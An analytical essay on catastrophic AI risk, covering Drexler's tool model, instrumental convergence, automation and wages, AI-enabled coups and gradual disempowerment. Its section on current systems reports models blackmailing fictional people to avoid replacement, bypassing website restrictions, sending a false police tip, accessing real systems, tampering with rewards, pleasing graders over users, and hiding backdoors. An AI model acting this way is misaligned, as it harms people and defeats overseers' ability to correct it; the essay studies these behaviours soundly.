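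Drexler's model explains the supply of AI better than the demand for it. A translation service is enough for someone who wants a contract in Portuguese, but someone who wants more money would rather have an agent that earns it. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, which revisits the report, Drexler judged that his model fitted the new reality quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had expected.

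By the end of 2026, AI agents were a mass-market product. In December, Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* reported that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to customers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through accounts the user has connected. Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

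Gwern was therefore right that customers want agents. Karnofsky was wrong to expect tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, though he may still be right that they are safer. Drexler can point out that Dots and Muse are products that a user connects to her accounts and can disconnect. Their popularity means that safety plans can no longer depend on machines not acting, but it doesn't show that agents pursue ends of their own.

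In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept that companies are building agents and propose a different kind of system to run alongside them. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain the data and another that answers questions by giving probabilities. Its training would reward accurate probabilities rather than results in the world. Even a pure forecaster can influence events, since a prediction that a candidate will win may help her win. They therefore suggest asking the Scientist AI what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect on anything. They expect more computing power to make the system safer, because its training problem has a single best solution and added computing power would bring the system closer to it.

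Scientists could use the Scientist AI directly, but its most important use may be as a guardrail. Before an agent acted, it would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the risk was too high. The threshold would have to be very strict. If agents took a million actions a day and the guardrail allowed any action with a risk of up to one in a million, it could still let through about one harmful action a day. Checking also takes time and money, so a company in a hurry would have the same reason to remove the guardrail as it has to remove a human supervisor. The proposal was still a research plan in 2025. Its main advantage over Karnofsky's is that it could help even in a world full of agents.

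### Why an agent might stop serving people

Whether agents go on serving their users depends on what they aim at. In a survey of the philosophical debate, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe an argument that some could become a catastrophe. Put as premises, it runs roughly like this:

- **A.** A machine can be extremely capable without being benevolent.
- **B.** Most goals give a capable agent reasons to gain resources and to prevent people from stopping it.
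- **C.** Some agents will be powerful enough to succeed, at the expense of things people need.
- **D.** So an agent could do catastrophic harm without any ill will, simply because it was indifferent to people.

The argument doesn't require the agents to be conscious or to have anything like human emotion. It also doesn't specify how they would become powerful. They might be far more intelligent than people, or there might be an enormous number of them, since software is easy to copy. People might also hand over power because it was convenient, for instance if an army let machines control its drones.

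Bostrom calls premise A the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill in finding the means to an end, which seems compatible with almost any end. A brilliant chemist can work on vaccines or on nerve gas. The thesis conflicts with a tradition going back to Immanuel Kant. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) describes this tradition as holding that more rational beings understand morality better and are better able to act on it. If this is true of machines, superintelligence should bring something like supermorality.

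Müller and Michael Cannon defended a version of this objection in 2021. They accept that a machine's skill at achieving goals may be independent of what those goals are. But they think a machine could threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence that included the ability to reflect on its goals and change them. Such a machine would look for ethical coherence, so it might give up a monstrous goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many people who were able to reflect have still threatened large parts of humanity. It is also unclear why a machine would need this richer intelligence to be dangerous. A system could plan a war extremely well without evaluating whether the war was just. The Kantian view gives some hope that certain machines would become moral, but people would be safe only if nearly every powerful machine did.

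Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, objects more convincingly that even if almost any goal is possible, the goals that matter are the ones developers actually produce, and human intentions and training data limit those. He is right, so premise A shows only that benevolence isn't automatic. The danger then depends on how reliably training produces the goals developers intend.

Training can go wrong in two ways. Developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, they rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, and it steered in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Developers may also reward the right thing, but the system learns the wrong lesson. Another system learnt to gather apples and avoid attacks by monsters, which involved collecting shields. When the researchers removed the monsters, it kept collecting shields. Neither system was dangerous,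 and better developers might have prevented both mistakes. But Bengio and colleagues think the first kind of mistake will be hard to eliminate, because nobody can list in advance everything an AI shouldn't do, just as nobody can write a law without loopholes.

Premise B is usually called instrumental convergence. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or buy more computing power. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on, although nobody gave it a wish to survive.

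Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects this. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans have both because they evolved as social animals that competed for food and status. Machines have no such history, so they will lack the drive unless somebody builds it in. This is a good reply to films about robot uprisings, but it doesn't answer Russell's example, in which the robot needs only the drive to fetch coffee. In a public exchange with Russell the same year, LeCun added that only an unbelievably stupid engineer would give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He and Russell therefore disagree mainly about how hard it is to write safeguards that work, and the boat race suggests this is harder than LeCun implies.

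Premise B is still too strong. Drexler argues that if almost any goal is possible, so are modest ones, and a system that only has to translate a page has little use for money. The law professor Peter Salib doubts that machines would want to improve themselves, because they might be unable to control the goals of their improved versions, which is close to the problem Good noticed in 1962. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined several supposedly universal sub-goals and found support for only some of them, though he assumed that a machine's desires were a random sample of all possible desires, which they won't be. "Many open-ended goals" would be more accurate than "most goals". Unfortunately, making a profit is an open-ended goal, and customers will pay for agents that pursue it.

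A powerful agent can harm people through indifference alone if it wants the same things they need. British farmers have nothing against skylarks, but since the 1970s many have switched from sowing cereals in spring to sowing in autumn, which leaves the crop too tall and dense for the birds to nest in, and the number of skylarks has fallen by more than half. Müller similarly notes that a superintelligence might end human life deliberately, or incidentally because it didn't care. The farmers could do this because they already controlled the fields. No AI system controls anything comparable, so C is a prediction about what machines will seize or what people will give them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations adopt AI slowly, people will at least have time to notice what they are giving machines.

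Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the outcome is close to certain. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so the systems end up with drives that nobody chose. Similarly, evolution shaped people to seek calories, but people invented sweeteners that have none. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the book's website, adds that engineers can't make an AI docile just by wanting it to be, and that training for effectiveness tends to make systems more driven.

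Critics attacked both the book's analogy with evolution and its certainty. The philosopher Will MacAskill objected that evolution is a poor guide because AI developers can choose what to train for, watch how a system behaves in many situations and study its inner workings. He also argued that a system whose goals are slightly wrong needn't try to overthrow anyone. Clara Collier complained in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, that the book depends on a very sudden jump in ability but gives little argument for one.

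Yudkowsky and Soares's reply to MacAskill is that developers can only practise on systems too weak to take over, and must get the first system strong enough to do so right without practice. How much this matters depends on how much more capable each system is than the last. If the difference is slight, developers can learn a good deal about the new system by testing the old one. If a feedback loop made AI progress ten times as fast, a year's progress would take about five weeks, and developers might not finish studying one system before its successor arrived. The estimates of r are too uncertain to show which will happen. They justify neither near-certainty that everyone would die nor much confidence in testing.

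### How current systems behave

The most alarming results come from Anthropic's tests in invented scenarios, where leading models from several companies blackmailed fictional people or took other harmful actions, in some cases to avoid being replaced. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says newer models no longer show it. If this is correct, LeCun was partly right, since the urge to survive came from stories rather than following logically from having goals. But no engineer intended the models to have this urge, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry about such unintended drives.

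Removing one bad behaviour doesn't remove the others. In later case studies, Anthropic found models acting against their instructions, for instance to protect another model or to influence a human colleague. The researchers designed these situations to bring out failures, so the results can't show how often models act this way in ordinary use.

Some incidents have happened outside invented scenarios. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that federal, state or local government agencies ran several of the sites, and that Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it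 couldn't finish a task as instructed.

One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the incident 72 days later, a delay the police called unacceptable.

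These cases support a mild form of premise B. An agent with an ordinary task can treat a restriction as an obstacle without any drive to survive or dominate. The false tip is a small example of harm without malice. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that a model was gathering power or following a long-term plan. A more capable model might behave better, because it would understand that the form was real, or it might be more persistent and better at getting round restrictions. The delay is more worrying than the tip, since developers can't correct conduct they haven't noticed.

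The company had reported more serious cases in July, in which three Claude models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says the models had been through their normal safety training but ran without the monitoring and filters it adds to public products. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026), the testers had also mistakenly told the models that there was no internet access, and in one case a real website had the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic still faulted the models for being reckless and for tending to explain away evidence that contradicted their first assumption.

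ITmedia also describes an experiment that gives more evidence about causes. Anthropic reviewed the tasks it used for trial-and-error training and found that more than 10% had faults, including rewards that a model could earn without doing the task properly. Its researchers then trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed this kind of cheating. In simulations, the model attacked computer systems and tried to alter its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor the models Anthropic had released did anything comparable.

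This is good evidence that small flaws in training can lead to dangerous behavior in quite different situations. It is weaker evidence about normal models, because the researchers deliberately concentrated the faulty tasks. The finding also identifies something developers can fix. Anthropic had already paused changes to these training tasks for about a month while it overhauled them. The company says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since added a monitor that can block a suspicious action during a test, end the task and alert a person.

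Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether training teaches models to please whoever or whatever grades them (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often.

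Drexler wrote in 2019 that systems trained by reinforcement learning don't seek rewards. The o3 result counts against this as a general rule, and it suggests that longer training could make a model less of a tool, since it would be serving the grader instead of the user. But the researchers planted the conflicting beliefs themselves and studied only one run of one model. The result doesn't show that o3 as released behaves this way, or that a far more capable system would try to control its grader rather than just satisfy it. Bengio and colleagues fear that such a system would try to take control, because once it controlled its own reward, it would have a reason to stop people from taking back control.

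In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons (*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, 2026). Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave its best guess that this was right in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). But METR based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to their safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

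METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and they made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's review is reassuring about the models of mid-2026, but the reassurance depends on their limited abilities, so it will weaken as models improve. A similar verdict on a superintelligence would need evidence about its aims, or about safeguards that work even if its aims are bad, and METR found both kinds lacking for present models.

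### What AI researchers expect

The usual source for researchers' views on extinction is a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues carried out in late 2023 and published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They received answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those they contacted. Not everyone answered the questions on extinction, which came in three versions:

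| Question: "What probability do you put on…" | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| the same outcome within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| the same outcome because people are unable to control future advanced AI? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

These answers are inconsistent. A catastrophe from loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered each version, but Grace and colleagues assigned them at random, so the wording probably explains most of the gap. Many respondents don't seem to have had a firm probability in mind. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

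Bengio and colleagues cite the survey for the claim that a large number of researchers see a more than 10% chance that superintelligence would end in catastrophe. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a figure of at least 10%. That is a large number, though it is less than half on most versions of the question. About two-thirds of respondents also thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Someone can consistently believe this and still put the chance of extinction at 5%, and whether that chance would be worth taking is a separate question.

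The survey is reasonable evidence that more than a few eccentrics fear extinction, but it is poor evidence of how likely extinction is, because people who know how to build AI aren't necessarily good at predicting its effects on society. The answers also predate the agents and mathematical results of 2026, which may have changed many minds in either direction. The question also covers more than extinction, so respondents could have counted a future in which people live comfortably but have no say in what happens to them.

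## How people could lose out even if the machines obey

Premise (4), that disruption on the scale of a singularity would be a disaster, could be true even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. A machine that obeys its owner needn't do anything for anyone else. Workers might lose their wages to machines, or a small group might use obedient machines to seize power. Even if nobody seized power, governments and markets might slowly stop serving people they no longer needed.

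### Wages when machines can do the work

Economists usually study automation with a task model. Producing anything involves many tasks, firms give each one to people or to machines depending on which is cheaper, and automation moves tasks from people to machines. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, starts from a simple version in which

output = A × K^α × L^(1−α).

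K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is the fraction of tasks that machines do, and it is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If machines do 40 of 100 equally important tasks, workers earn 60% of output. If they take over 55 more, workers earn 5%.

Workers can still earn more as their share falls, provided output grows enough. In this example it grows tenfold, and that isn't enough:

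| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 5% |
| Total wages | 60 | 50 |
| Income of owners | 40 | 950 |

Total wages fall by about 17% in an economy ten times as large. They would have risen if labour's share had stayed above 6%, so the result depends on the share falling almost to zero. No comparable fall has happened before. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) cites an estimate that labour's share of corporate income worldwide fell by about 5 percentage points between 1975 and 2012. If the share fell by 10 points while output grew tenfold, total wages would be more than eight times as high as before.

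In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), labour's share of income falls once AI can replace workers fairly easily, but the wage falls only if replacing them is easier still. Between those two thresholds, workers get a smaller share of the total but are still better off. Average pay can also be misleading. Edhan and Hellman (2026) show in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* that close to full automation, total labour income can shrink while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. If a quarter of the workers in the example kept their jobs, they would earn on average more than three times as much as before, and everyone else would earn nothing.

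Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Nobody would then pay a worker more than it costs to have a computer do the same work. If $5 of computing power replaces an hour of bookkeeping, a bookkeeper can't earn more than $5 an hour. Output grows with the supply of computing power while wages stay under this limit, so labour's share of income tends towards zero.

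Restrepo nevertheless proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce what they used to produce. If that were more than they were adding to the economy outside, moving them would raise total output, which can't happen in a competitive economy that already uses its workers efficiently.

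The proof depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce resources. If farmers in the zone had to outbid data centres for land and energy, they might not be able to go on as before. Restrepo thinks this exception is limited, because AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and because workers and landowners together would still gain. Workers who rent their homes might not share in that gain.

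Matthew Barnett takes the exception much more seriously in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He treats AI as a huge addition to the workforce. In an economy where output depends on labour, capital and land with exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, wages would fall by 84% if AI made the workforce a hundred times as large and nothing else changed. If capital also grew a hundredfold, output would be 63 times as high, but wages would still be 37% lower because the amount of land is fixed. Barnett thinks better technology might make up the difference for many years, until it approaches physical limits. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100.

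### Horses and weak links

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, and about 3 million by 1960. Some people expect the same to happen to human workers. The usual reply is that everyone has a comparative advantage in something. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still hire the secretary, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. Similarly, even if machines were better than people at everything, it would be best to use them for the work where their lead was largest and leave the rest to people.

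This is correct, but it doesn't establish how much the work would pay. Horses presumably had a comparative advantage too, but their work wasn't worth the cost of feeding them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before, and that no economic law guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one.

In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) gives better reasons why people might do well. Engines were better than horses by about the same margin at everything horses did. AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and only slightly ahead, or behind, at others, so there is more to gain from dividing the work between them. People, unlike horses, can also use new technology. And people own the machines, so they will spend some of the proceeds on things that other people make.

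The first reason fits today's uneven systems, but it would weaken if developers closed the gaps. Tabarrok himself says that robots of roughly human intelligence would be worrying if they replaced many workers without adding much to growth. His second reason depends on whether technology that assists workers keeps up with technology that replaces them. In a toy model by a commenter on *Learning more from horse employment history*, people stay employed as long as it does, but human labour eventually becomes obsolete if the assisting technology improves by 1 or 2% a year and the replacing technology by 10% or more. The third reason depends on who owns the machines, since a few thousand owners might not want many waiters.

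The most important objection to the horse comparison comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They treat tasks as links in a chain, so that doing one task extremely well is no substitute for doing another badly. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of output, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

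where σ measures how easily some tasks can stand in for others. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. Infinite productivity at half of everything people are paid to do, about a third of the economy, would then raise output by less than a fifth. To get a tenfold rise this way, machines would have to master tasks that account for about 99.5% of output.

People who did the remaining tasks would be extremely valuable. If machines could never do 3% of tasks, labour's share would in the long run climb towards 100% instead of falling to zero. Similarly, computers are everywhere, but they have become so cheap that information technology still earns only around 2 to 3% of GDP in Jones's data. The worked example could therefore come true only if machines took over practically everything.

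Nobody knows whether some tasks will stay with people. Jones and Tonetti say people will probably keep tasks such as looking after a confused patient with dementia and running a kindergarten class for decades. Restrepo doubts that people will insist on a human therapist when they could have a tireless team of artificial ones that knows them perfectly. The formula is also very sensitive to σ. If σ were 0.75, output would more than triple once machines mastered the same third of the economy. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, which they call a "heroic" step.

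Rising wages are weak evidence that wages will keep rising, so wage figures may not show in time whether workers will lose out. If AI continues past patterns, Jones and Tonetti's growth projections look the same for about 75 years, whether machines eventually do all tasks or only 97% of them. Restrepo adds that if computing power is plentiful and the limit is what AI can do, workers whose skills AI can't yet reproduce earn a premium, then lose it suddenly when it can. That would be harder on some of them than Engels' pause was on British workers, whose wages still rose slowly.

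The obvious remedy is to share the proceeds. In the worked example, a tax of just over 1% on the owners' 950 would replace the 10 that workers lost, but restoring workers to 60% of all income would take a tax of 58%. The money might also have to cross borders, and a call centre worker in Manila can't vote for a tax on data centres in Texas.

### A small group that needs no helpers

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow detained the Soviet president and sent tanks into the city. The KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A coup needs soldiers to fight, officials to keep working and workers not to strike en masse, and any of these groups can refuse.

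Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. If machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, it matters much less whether people refuse. They describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could openly deploy systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty that went undetected as governments and armies adopted them. Or a group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons that nobody else could match. The people best placed to do this are heads of state, military commanders and the heads of AI companies.

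Exclusive access is the easiest of these to imagine because it already partly exists. OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers came from a model the company hadn't released. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects that the process is confidential even though it gives the federal government priority access. A government may have good reasons to see new systems first, such as repairing its own computers before hackers attack them. But if the terms are secret, outsiders can't check that it uses its early access only for such purposes.

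Some evidence suggests that secret loyalties are possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Loyalty to a person would be much harder to instil and conceal, since the model would have to recognise that person's interests in new situations and hide its loyalty through years of use. The experiment shows only that passing a safety test doesn't rule out such a loyalty.

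Armed forces have begun to adopt AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), eight leading AI companies agreed in May to deploy their systems on the American military's classified networks. Having eight suppliers makes it harder for one company's system with a hidden loyalty to control everything, but it does not protect against a commander whom all eight systems obey. But software on a network is far from an army of machines, and people still guard the bases, repair the vehicles and run the power stations.

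The argument about weak links applies here too. A new regime needs nearly every essential job done, so a single group it can't replace, such as the engineers who run the electricity grid, could bring it down. Destruction is easier because breaking one link is enough, so a small group could do terrible damage long before it could govern. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of someone who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

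A takeover by an AI company looks unlikely while people make up nearly all of the armed forces. An elected president who refused to leave office would need much less help from machines, because he would already command the army and would have to replace only the units that might disobey. The risk grows with each army or police job that a machine takes over, whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who sees no risk of superintelligence at all and considers the "technofascists" who control the technology to be the danger.

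The natural remedy is to build military and government systems that refuse clearly illegal orders, and to let independent auditors check them for hidden loyalties. But this requires the machines to disobey sometimes, which people who worry about machines with aims of their own want to prevent. Published rules that courts can inspect would be a reasonable compromise. They would work well if a general ordered machines to fire on parliament, but less well if two candidates both claimed to have won an election and the machines had to decide which was the lawful president.

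### Institutions that no longer need people

Power could also slip away from people without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's work and thought.
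3. If machines replace people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, machines will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so people who lose influence over one will tend to lose it over the others.
6. People could therefore end up permanently unable to command resources or influence what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

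The second kind of influence in (2) is easy to overlook because it has always been there. Thousands of strangers grow, ship and brew coffee for someone in a rich city because she can pay for it, and she can pay mainly because she can do useful work. Governments similarly need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this need did much to bring about public education and the vote. They compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies with today's oil states, which need less from their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

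Culture also depends on people. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful it can become. If machines could write, spread and refine ideas among themselves, this limit would disappear.

People could lose influence even if machines do what they are told. Suppose a company's directors tell their system to raise profits, and it does. Companies that check every decision fall behind, so the directors check fewer each year. A minister who wants shorter queues lets software decide benefit claims, and the queues get shorter. The directors and the minister get what they asked for, but together their choices leave people with less control, an outcome nobody chose. The companies' owners may lose their influence along with everyone else if they have to hand over more and more decisions to stay in business.

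Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people are rich but have little say in what the economy produces or how the state treats them. Whether that is a disaster depends on what makes a life good, and a hedonist might think it isn't. In the worse one, machines outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford food. That would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

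Obedient machines could help people keep power if they would otherwise lose it mainly because they didn't understand what was happening. People could ask their AI advisers which policies would leave their grandchildren powerless, and then avoid those policies. Such advice would help less if people would lose power because of competition. Two rival countries may both know that automating their armies is dangerous, and both do it because neither trusts the other to hold back. Honest advisers could help them negotiate and verify an agreement, but the countries would still have to want one.

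*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts tend to assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might instead bring strikes, unpaid mortgages and governments that promise to shut down data centres. Edhan and Hellman describe an economic brake on automation. Workers' savings provide part of the money for new machines, so rapid automation can cut off its own funding. The brake fails at what they call breakaway, when machines bring in enough income to pay for further automation. After that, investors no longer need workers' savings either, which supports Kulveit and colleagues' third step.

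The claim that governments look after people mainly because they need them is also doubtful. Democracies spend large sums on pensioners and on people too disabled to work. Defenders of the argument can answer that pensioners vote, have working children and paid taxes for decades, all within a system that developed when the state needed most adults. The evidence from oil states is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) studied data going back to 1800 and found no sign that oil and minerals made countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the effect appeared only around 1980, after governments had taken control of their oil industries. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one.

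Norway's example suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they exist before it arrives. The first three steps of the argument seem plausible as an account of incentives. The claim of permanence in the last step needs more support, because people have often won back rights they had lost. But they did so largely through strikes, protests and mutinies, which would achieve little against a state whose workers and police were machines.

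### What each remedy would fix

Restrepo mentions that governments could share the gains by paying everyone a universal income, or by treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. Either policy would deal with low wages if it were large enough, but it wouldn't stop a coup, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution could speed up gradual disempowerment. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. If the citizens depend on the government's payments instead, it gains power over them. Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help balance the budget.

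Shared ownership is somewhat better protected. In the worked example, citizens who owned a fifth of the machines would receive 190 a year, more than three times what all workers earned before. If their shares carried votes, they would also keep some say over the companies. But they might well vote for whatever raised their returns, including handing more decisions to machines, and they would still depend on courts and police to protect their property. Workers are in a much stronger position to demand a stake before breakaway, while investors still want their savings and employers still need their labour.

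The main political agreements of 2026 deal with other problems. On September 29th leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31st. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could make a secret loyalty harder to hide, if the standards require them to look for one. Company audits would do little to restrain a president who misused systems his own government controlled, and they wouldn't raise wages.

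Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

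The second and third guardrails would make it harder for a company to build up dangerous abilities in secret. The fourth comes closest to addressing who benefits, but it does not cover income or ownership. An earlier G20 text, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), opens with productivity, competitiveness and growth, which would increase total wealth without determining who gets it.

The compact is also only a proposal. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the summit to November 27th and 28th, 2027. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait until then to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

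Burnham's central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI. It would rule out some forms of gradual disempowerment if governments applied it to whole institutions as well as to individual machines. But it doesn't specify which humans should have control, so a dictator with an army of perfectly obedient robots would satisfy it.

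## How to weigh the benefits against the risk of catastrophe

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Even if people agreed on that figure, and on a 95% chance of cures and abundance, they could still disagree about whether to build superintelligence, because they could value the good outcome differently. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate the largest risk worth taking, and their answers range from almost nothing to over 90%. They disagree more about the value of wealth, longer lives and people who don't exist yet than about AI.

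### Wealth against survival

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. People choose how many years, T, to run it. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount forever. Running the AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(0.1T) and leaves a chance of survival of e^(−0.01T). After 40 years, consumption is e^4, or about 55, times as high. The chance of survival is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the risk of extinction is 33%.

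Let u(c) be the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from consuming c, with death counted as zero. If g is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk, expected utility is proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c), where c grows at rate g.

One more year with the AI costs δ × u(c), the chance of losing everything. It adds g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. The extra year is therefore worth it as long as

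u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it at about 6 for an average American, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. So people should leave the AI on until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

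How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich someone already is. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold to bring it from 6 to 10. Economists also use utility that flattens faster, as measured by a number called γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If γ is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. It is 6 today and can never reach 7.

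| | Logarithmic (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility today | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Utility with 55 times the consumption | 10 | 6.98 | 6.50 |
| The same, times a 67% chance of survival | 6.7 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Best time to run the AI | 40 years | 4.5 years | 2.4 years |
| Total risk of extinction accepted | 33% | 4% | 2% |

Even in the logarithmic case, people accept a one in three chance of extinction to raise expected utility by only 12%. The result also depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so nobody should switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both figures, and no one can measure the risk precisely enough to tell them apart when the AI doesn't exist.

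Poorer people have more reason to accept the risk. With a γ of 2 and the 2% yearly risk, the average American should refuse to run the AI. Someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at only 2.5 years' consumption, so that person would do best to run the AI for about five years and accept a 10% chance of extinction.

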